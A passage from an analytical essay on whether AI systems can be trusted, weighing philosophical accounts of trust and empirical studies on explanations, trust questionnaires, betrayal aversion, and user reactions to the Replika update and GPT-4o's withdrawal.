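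Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender is trustworthy, but only for keeping people watching. It is not trustworthy for preventing conspiracy theories, which is not part of its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a killing when his boss orders it. The comparison suggests that trustworthiness also depends on who is trusting, since the gang member's victim cannot trust him as the boss can. Similarly, YouTube might be able to trust the recommender with its advertising income even if viewers could not trust it with their time.

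In *Trustworthy AI*, Nyrup proposes instead that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. A system that recommends news would then have some of an editor's obligations, without needing to be conscious or morally responsible. Kelp and Simion object that machines have taken over human roles in factories without becoming subject to moral norms. They agree that moral norms govern whether and how people should use the recommender, but deny that these norms affect how trustworthy it is.

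On the function account, Ines's two computer agents differ even though they passed the same tests. The client's agent's function is to increase her savings, and the seller's agent's function is to earn commission. So she can trust only the client's agent with her savings, while the company can trust the seller's agent with its income. This matches the common judgment. But the agents would still have different functions if the commission were fixed forever and their advice could never differ. Anyone who thinks there would then be no difference in trust has to reject this part of the account.

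The account is also more compatible with the reductive proposal than its talk of obligations suggests. A specification can state a system's function, just as it can state the purposes in Søgaard's account. The only remaining question is how dependably the system fulfils that function, which engineers can test.

### If trust needs something that AI lacks

Suppose that Ryan is right, so that trust requires an extra factor and no AI system can have it. The reductive proposal then fails as an account of trust, because the adviser who cares about Ines has something that is not on the list. But it does not follow that anything is missing from the list for AI. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

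- All trust reduces to reliance on measurable properties.
- Everything that we may properly expect *of an AI system* reduces to measurable properties.

Ryan's argument refutes the broader claim and supports the narrower one. If a machine cannot have goodwill, nobody can properly fault it for lacking it, and the remaining expectations concern how well and dependably it works. An engineer who accepted this argument would have to rename her checklist but might not have to change any of its items. Philosophers who think that machines can have goodwill or commitments pose a bigger problem for her because, if they are right, her list omits something that a machine could have.

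Zanotti and colleagues want to keep a notion of trustworthy AI, separate from trust between people, to capture the ethical choices involved in designing and using a system. A list of properties that includes fairness and privacy covers some of these choices, but others, such as whether to build the system at all, are the responsibility of its makers, and no property of the system settles them.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs raise a different difficulty, arguing that counting errors does not reveal what the errors are like. Suppose an oncologist makes 950 correct judgements in 1,000 and an AI system makes 990, and the two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. If reliability is all that matters, the patient should believe the system. But AI systems sometimes make errors that no person would make, which Rathkopf and Heinrichs call strange errors. In one well-known experiment, researchers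 altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the change, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

A system that makes fewer errors than an oncologist can still do more harm. Suppose the oncologist makes 50 errors that each do one unit of harm. The system makes ten, of which eight do one unit each and two are strange errors that do 30 units each. The oncologist's errors then do 50 units of harm and the system's do 68. Someone who defends the reduction can add the severity of errors to the list, since it can be measured too. This works for errors that someone has already seen, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs expect strange errors to create risks that nobody could have anticipated. They therefore want injured patients to receive restitution even when no one is to blame.

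### Choosing a concept of trust

Kelp and Simion also give a practical reason for wanting an account on which AI can be trustworthy. AI systems diagnose certain cancers better than doctors, and people will suffer if they refuse to trust these systems. This may be a reason to adopt a concept of trust that covers machines, though it does not show that our present concept does. Viehoff treats the whole dispute as a problem of conceptual engineering, that is, of working out which concept it would be best to have. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet", which excluded Pluto, because the definition fitted their theories better.

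Viehoff compares concepts of trust that apply only to agents with concepts, such as Nguyen's and Ferrario's, that also apply to objects. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate, explain how they feel when trust fails, and account for distrust. He finds neither kind clearly better. Both capture important differences. Agent-centred concepts separate people who have been promised something from Kant's neighbours, who relied on his regular walks to tell the time, while concepts that cover objects separate using a tool warily from building it into the way one acts.

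One possible argument for the agent-centred side is that broken trust feels like betrayal, and only an agent can betray us. Viehoff concludes instead that broken trust essentially involves surprise, not the full emotion of betrayal. He notes that a lecturer whose student misses an online appointment is only a little annoyed, although he trusted the student to come, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. But surprise seems too weak to identify broken trust, since a visitor whose chair collapses is very surprised whether or not she had ever trusted it.

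Viehoff thinks either concept would do if everyone knew which one they were using. In practice people may call a program trustworthy in the broad sense while still assuming that it means well, and companies may benefit from the confusion. Ryan would prevent this by reserving the word for people. Viehoff points out a drawback: if a machine is not the kind of thing we can trust, we can't distrust it either, and can only decide not to rely on it.

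That may not help someone who has no choice. Suppose every landlord in town uses a program to score applicants, so a tenant can hardly avoid relying on it. She can distrust the landlord or the software company, and they are often the right people to blame. But she may have nothing against either, and believe only that the program misjudges people who are paid in cash. Viehoff wants her to be able to say that she distrusts the program. He adds that public distrust can push designers to meet higher standards, as trusting a teenager can encourage responsibility. He sees some reason to prefer a middle position like Nickel's, which applies trust to machines but keeps the expectation that they *ought* to perform.

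Someone who defends the reductive proposal as a better concept can apply the same tests to it. The proposal distinguishes trust from some reliance, since the traveller on the rotten bridge relies on it without believing that it is sound. Distrust is harder for the defender to explain. A flu classifier can't predict the weather, but nobody distrusts it about the weather, because that is not its job. To explain this, the defender has to mention what the system is for, which brings in something like Kelp and Simion's functions.

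### Several kinds of trust

These concepts compete only if trust is a single thing. If Kant's neighbours never question his punctuality, they trust him by Nguyen's standard but not by Baier's. Nguyen and Baier may each be right about a different kind of trust. Viehoff acknowledges this possibility but leaves it aside, partly because it may be impossible to say what purpose such a varied concept should serve.

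Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, defends pluralism, the view that trust comes in many forms. He argues that theories that recognize only one form repeatedly face counterexamples, often drawn from other plausible theories. If they exclude these cases, they either have implausible implications or fail to explain how people with different interests cooperate. Pope holds that all forms of trust share the function of disposing people to rely on others, but under different conditions, such as goodwill in a friend or competence in a colleague. On this view people can trust AI, and the important question is whether they should.

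If there are several kinds of trust, the reductive proposal is unlikely to have a single answer. Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust and Baron's between moderate and strong trust already suggest this. But such pluralism risks settling disagreements too easily, since any theory can be kept as a description of one more kind of trust. Pope also accepts that his theory is descriptive and counts even abusive forms of trust as trust, so a patient could not use it alone to decide which kind to place in a diagnostic program.

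### Agents that accept instructions

Most of these arguments were about systems that classify images or estimate risks. AI agents in 2026 carry out long tasks on their users' instructions, and some developers publish the values they want their models to act on. Jones wrote in 1996 that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted, so she did not rule out trusting machines in principle.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train for under $200, and it agrees and says it will check with her before spending more. By Hawley's standard this looks like a commitment. The user knows what the agent has undertaken, plans around it, and can complain if it spends $300. The agent's motives don't matter, because Hawley does not require any. Distrust also makes sense, since the user may believe the agent has undertaken the task and still decide to book the train herself.

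The opposing answer is that someone who makes a commitment must be able to answer for breaking it. The agent cannot repay the extra $100, and its developer may replace it or change its values next month. On this view, the published values are the company's commitment about how its product will behave, much like the guarantee on a car. The point about repayment is relatively weak, because employees can make commitments even though one who overspends may also leave the employer to pay. The point about replacement is stronger, because an employee whose character someone else could rewrite overnight could hardly promise anything. Hawley does not define commitment, so her theory alone cannot settle whether the agent can make one.

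Responsiveness is easier to test. Testers could give an agent the same task many times and, in half the trials, add that the user is counting on the result and cannot check it. If the agent takes more care in those trials, or is quicker to admit what it cannot do, it behaves as Jones's definition requires. Being open about its limits would also serve her wish that those we can count on make themselves known. Someone who considers responsiveness a pattern of behaviour could conclude that such an agent is responsive.

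A sceptic will reply that the agent may be reacting to a sentence about the user's dependence rather than to the dependence itself. Confidence tricksters also pay close attention to who is counting on them. The test can also miss a caring agent, because one that took the greatest possible care with everyone would behave no differently when someone depended on it. If responsiveness requires real regard for the user, the test cannot establish it. If a pattern of behaviour is enough, responsiveness is one more measurable property, and a defender of the reductive proposal can add it to the list.

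## What experiments, surveys and users' reactions show

Many arguments about trust in AI depend on assumptions about users, for example that explanations lead people to trust a system, or that people feel betrayed when something they trust fails them. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but their results are evidence about trust only if the questionnaire or task measures trust rather than something similar.

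### The correlation between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). This means that explainability and trust have about 4% of their variation in common, which is the square of the correlation. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in their summary but weak in their results. By the convention they cite, any correlation below 0.3 is weak.

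The correlation between explainability and trust varied widely around the average. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, the reported spread puts about 95% of them between roughly 0.01 and 0.37. Explainability, then, is almost unrelated to trust in some settings and noticeably related to it in others.

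Even a much higher correlation would not show that explainability is part of trust and not just a cause of it. Atf and Lewis also limit trust to confidence and predictability, leaving out the emotional side of trust between people. If trust includes an expectation of goodwill, their analysis could not have detected it. They also report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews or observation, and it is not obvious how to turn interview findings into a correlation.

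One study they describe suggests what might account for some of the missing 96%. Researchers in Vienna worked with local residents on a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the data and calculations, but it did not much affect how they used the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had made it rather than a profit-seeking company. A measure of a system's explainability leaves out this trust in the people behind it.

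### Explanations with nothing in them

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues reported an experiment at a library copying machine. A researcher asked each of 120 people who were about to use it for permission to go first. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher added "because I'm in a rush". But 93% also agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information to the request.

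In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same thing with an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for their mother, who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, for example that the app used age, weight and height to calculate the calories the mother needed. The other ten saw empty explanations, for example that the app needed these details because they were necessary for the algorithm.

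| Explanations in the app | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups are too small to show that empty explanations work as well as real ones. Six people in the group with real explanations agreed strongly that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the group with empty ones, and all 30 participants had a background in computing. The empty explanations also had some content. One told users that they would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is poor, but the explanation still promises the best result, and the four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

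A larger experiment avoids some of these problems, though it measured satisfaction instead of trust. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to claim their state pension. After each practice question, a third of the participants read an explanation that could help with the next one, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third read only that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The rest got the right answer and no explanation.

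In the test that followed, people who had read useful explanations were wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.0 for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between useful explanations and none was not, at least on this measure. The two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, so asking users how satisfied they were would not have shown which explanations taught them anything.

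Empty explanations do not always raise trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that bogus explanations made people less likely to follow an AI when guessing whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. An explanation that looks wrong may be worse than none, whereas an empty one such as "because the algorithm takes them into account" gives the reader nothing to disagree with. The source may matter as well. Shymanski and colleagues mention a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations raised trust if people thought they came from a human, but not if they thought they came from a machine.

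These experiments show that trust can rise without any rise in explainability. They are weaker evidence against the reductive proposal than they may seem, because it explains trust by the properties people *believe* a system has, and people who read an empty explanation may believe the system is explainable. In the diet experiment, both groups that read explanations gave similar ratings of how well they understood the app.

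*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found the same link when a language model wrote text to accompany visual explanations. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust, and a statistical analysis suggested that the first increase led to the second. But people who like a system may rate both highly, and their ratings don't test how well they understood.

### Explanations written by language models

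Older explanation tools produced charts and lists of weights, while language models produce fluent prose, which may persuade people whether or not it is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed them a model's answers to very hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Few could have solved the problems themselves, so they had to rely on what they saw beside the answer.

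There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), a summary of that trace, an explanation that argued for the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against it. The accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report imply the following rates:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
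|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but the table only partly supports this. These explanations led people to accept many more correct answers and only slightly more wrong ones. The increase for wrong answers was two to five points, which could easily be chance with about 100 wrong answers in each group. *False trust*, their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47%) among people who saw no explanation and lowest (41%) among those who saw arguments for and against. So the explanations probably carried some information, though not much, since even the best groups judged only 60% of the answers correctly.

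Participants also rated the traces and summaries least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. Yet the traces raised acceptance as much as anything else tested. This fits poorly with the idea that explanations raise trust by making people feel that they understand.

Like the acceptance rates for generated code, these figures measure reliance. They are better evidence about whether people rely on the right answers than about any attitude that involves more than reliance.

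### What the studies mean by trust

Researchers often do not say what they are measuring. In *Trust in AI* (2024), Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues sorted 329 papers by topic and counted 53 on trust and explainability, transparency or interpretability, but only 16 on theories and definitions of trust. Duenser and Douglas found that papers on responsible AI repeatedly used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, although a questionnaire can measure trust but not trustworthiness.

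Definitions of trust also conflict. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* quotes an influential 1995 definition from psychology by Roger Mayer and colleagues, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". By that definition, a doctor who constantly checks a system may still trust it completely, whereas by Ferrario's, checking lowers her trust. A researcher who gave her a questionnaire and another who counted her second opinions might therefore report opposite results.

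The same review holds that proper secondary research on trust is impossible without a common definition, which would undermine any meta-analysis. That seems a little strong as a general rule, because a correlation that appeared under every definition would be worth knowing about. But part of the variation that Atf and Lewis found may come from studies that measured different things under one name, which is a good reason not to put much weight on their exact figure.

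Trust scores sometimes look unreliable. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of a program that decides which settings to try next in a series of trials. Explanations as rules, pictures or text all raised the total score on a standard trust questionnaire. One score that rose was for propensity to trust, which psychologists usually regard as a general tendency people already have. A few explanations of one program should hardly change it. Perhaps the participants rated everything on the form a bit more positively.

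### Trust in capacity and moral trust

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, whose scheme Wood borrowed for his opaque military system, designed a questionnaire that can detect more than one kind of trust. In their study *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, 759 people read a short story about a robot, rated the robot on 16 words such as "skilled" and "principled", read that its behaviour had changed, and rated it again. In one story, an airport robot chooses suspicious travellers for a search. A month later, it either chooses them in ten cases out of ten, up from seven, or ignores the airport's procedures.

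Ratings of the robot as reliable and capable rose and fell together, and ratings of it as ethical and sincere formed a second group that did the same. Ullman and Malle call the first group capacity trust and the second moral trust. The two groups were still fairly similar, and news about the robot's reliability also affected ratings other than reliability, so they describe the support for their theory as partial.

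In one change to the story that bears directly on transparency, some participants read that the robot now told people the reason for its choices, while others read that it did not tell them the real reason. This had very little effect on any of the ratings, including sincerity. A single sentence in a story may be too weak a test, but one might expect people who cared greatly about transparency to react to a robot that concealed its reasons.

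Later work added a fifth kind of rating. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a study in which 92 people sorted 41 words related to trust into as many groups as they liked, from two to six, and then named the groups. About three quarters made at least four groups. The most common names included "competent", "dependable", "moral", "honest", "caring" and "kind". The last two are some evidence that goodwill is part of the ordinary idea of trust, as Baier thought. However, when people rate a particular robot or person, the separate scores tend to correlate, and analyses usually find only two factors.

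The questionnaire also lets people answer "Does Not Fit". They choose this more often for simple robots, especially for moral questions. Ryan and others argue that moral trust does not apply to machines at all, but ordinary people seem to distinguish between simple machines and complicated ones. Their readiness to say that they trust an AI, but not that they trust the moon, also suggests that they make such a distinction, though they may be wrong to do so.

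*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that a scale tested on written stories may not work when people meet a robot. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) did use a real robot, which an operator secretly controlled. After the robot did something meant to violate people's trust, their moral trust in it fell significantly (*p* = 0.003), but their trust in its performance did not fall significantly (*p* = 0.07). However, only 14 people's results were usable, and 0.07 is close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that trust in its performance may have fallen too.

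If people do have two kinds of trust in robots, the reductive proposal must also account for the moral kind, because accuracy and robustness correspond only to the other kind. But the airport robot lost moral trust by ignoring procedures, and an inspector could count how often it did that. None of the stories described two robots with the same conduct and different motives, like Ines's two agents. The studies show that people judge machines by more than competence, but not whether the rest can be measured.

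### Airbags that kill

In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published experiments on whether people can feel betrayed by a product. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes the choice participants were given between two cars that differed only in their airbags. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car has a 2% risk of dying. The driver of the second has a 1% risk, plus a further 0.01% risk that the airbag will deploy with enough force to kill someone who would otherwise have survived.

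In a million serious accidents, about 20,000 drivers of the first car would die, compared with about 10,100 drivers of the second. Yet many people prefer the first. In later studies by Koehler and Gershoff, most participants avoided the safer airbag, according to ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*. They were willing to accept about 9,900 extra deaths in a million accidents to avoid 100 deaths caused by the airbag.

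Koehler and Gershoff call this betrayal aversion. An airbag cannot promise anything, but people buy it for protection and seem to feel betrayed when it harms them. In the earlier experiments, participants also judged treason by an army officer to be a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor, presumably because the officer has a duty to protect the country. This fits Hawley's view that trust involves a commitment.

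The choice of airbag has another possible explanation. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die, and they might apply this to airbags without feeling betrayed. *Safety First?*, by Koehler and Gershoff, describes the five later studies, in which the aversion weakened when the product caused harm by failing to act rather than by acting, when people saw the risks in a picture, or when they chose for somebody else. This suggests a strong emotion that people can partly put aside, though not necessarily a mistake. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), Koehler and Gershoff defended the aversion against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had treated such reactions as moral rules of thumb that misfire.

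If people do feel betrayed by an airbag, the feeling could be about the airbag or the company that sold it. The experiments do not separate the two, and neither possibility would show that the airbag had really betrayed anyone.

### Losing to a person and losing to a machine

Economists measure betrayal aversion with money. Suppose you can keep $10 or let a stranger decide whether you end up with more or less. You state the lowest probability of a good outcome at which you would take the risk, then do the same for a lottery with the same prizes. If you demand a 60% chance from the stranger but only 50% from the lottery, the extra ten percentage points measure how much you dislike the idea of betrayal. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran such an experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and found that people generally demand better odds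 from a person than from a lottery.

The average can mislead here too. When Aimone and colleagues gave both choices to 56 students, they demanded on average a 53.5% chance from a person and 49.4% from a lottery. But only 45% of the students demanded more from the person, while 23% made no distinction and 32% demanded more from the lottery. Either a third of people like to depend on others, or the method picks up a lot of careless answers.

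Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, replaced the lottery with a machine that copied human choices and so treated people well or badly exactly as often as humans did. Participants trusted the machine more than they trusted humans, even after the researchers allowed for their beliefs about what the other side would do and their dislike of unknown odds. Participants also showed more anger towards the humans, as measured by software that reads facial expressions.

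This is close to a laboratory version of Kant and the bell-ringer. It supports the claim that trusting a person involves more than predicting what they will do, and suggests that people expect less of this extra element from a machine. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI products, because the machine in the experiment only repeated other people's choices, and no company had told participants that it would be on their side.

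Other experiments have found *less* trust in machines. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports a study in which people played five games for money. They cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT had made the other player's decision, because they expected it to be selfish and unfair. This is consistent with the result with the copying machine, because people in that experiment knew the odds were the same, whereas here they expected ChatGPT to treat them worse. That expectation is enough to explain their caution, without any fear of betrayal.

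In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveyed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found that people sometimes neglect useful systems, because they find them opaque or distrust the institutions behind them, and sometimes rely too much on bad ones. This evidence doesn't fit a general dislike of algorithms or a general liking for them.

### Replika and GPT-4o

People in these experiments usually interact with a machine for less than an hour. Users of the companion app Replika had often talked to the same character for months when, in February 2023, the app's maker stopped the characters from engaging in erotic role play. Many users wrote that their companion had become cold or was no longer the same person. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), studied users' posts and ran follow-up experiments. Users who thought their companion's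 identity had changed were more likely to mourn the companion and to value the new version less than the old one.

OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but it withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Huiqian Lai (2026), in *Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep it. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o and complained that they could no longer work as well without it. Others had lost a companion. Users also objected that the company had given them no choice, and Lai found that this helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

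The first complaint is about performance, and the reductive proposal can account for it. A newer model may score higher on every public test and still be worse for a novelist who liked how the old one wrote. Søgaard's definition allows for this because it refers to each user's own tasks.

Grief over a companion chatbot is harder to classify, but it is not obviously a sign of broken trust. People grieve for a dog that dies of old age, even though the dog has not let them down. Attachment and trust often go together, and someone who confides in a chatbot every night probably has both, but a post that reads "I miss him" is evidence only of attachment. A defender could even describe companionship as one more task that the new version does badly, though few of the mourners would accept that description.

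The third complaint comes closest to a charge of betrayal, and it was mostly about the companies. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said users would get plenty of notice if GPT-4o were ever withdrawn, but they got about two weeks. A subscriber who had relied on that statement had a reason to feel betrayed by OpenAI. It is harder to see what reason anyone would have to feel betrayed by GPT-4o, since OpenAI made the decision to withdraw it.

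Posts like these show that some people's attitude to a chatbot goes well beyond predicting how it will perform, but not whether that attitude is appropriate toward a chatbot. They also cannot show how common any of these feelings are, because contented or indifferent users had little reason to write, and a campaign attracts people who already agree with it.
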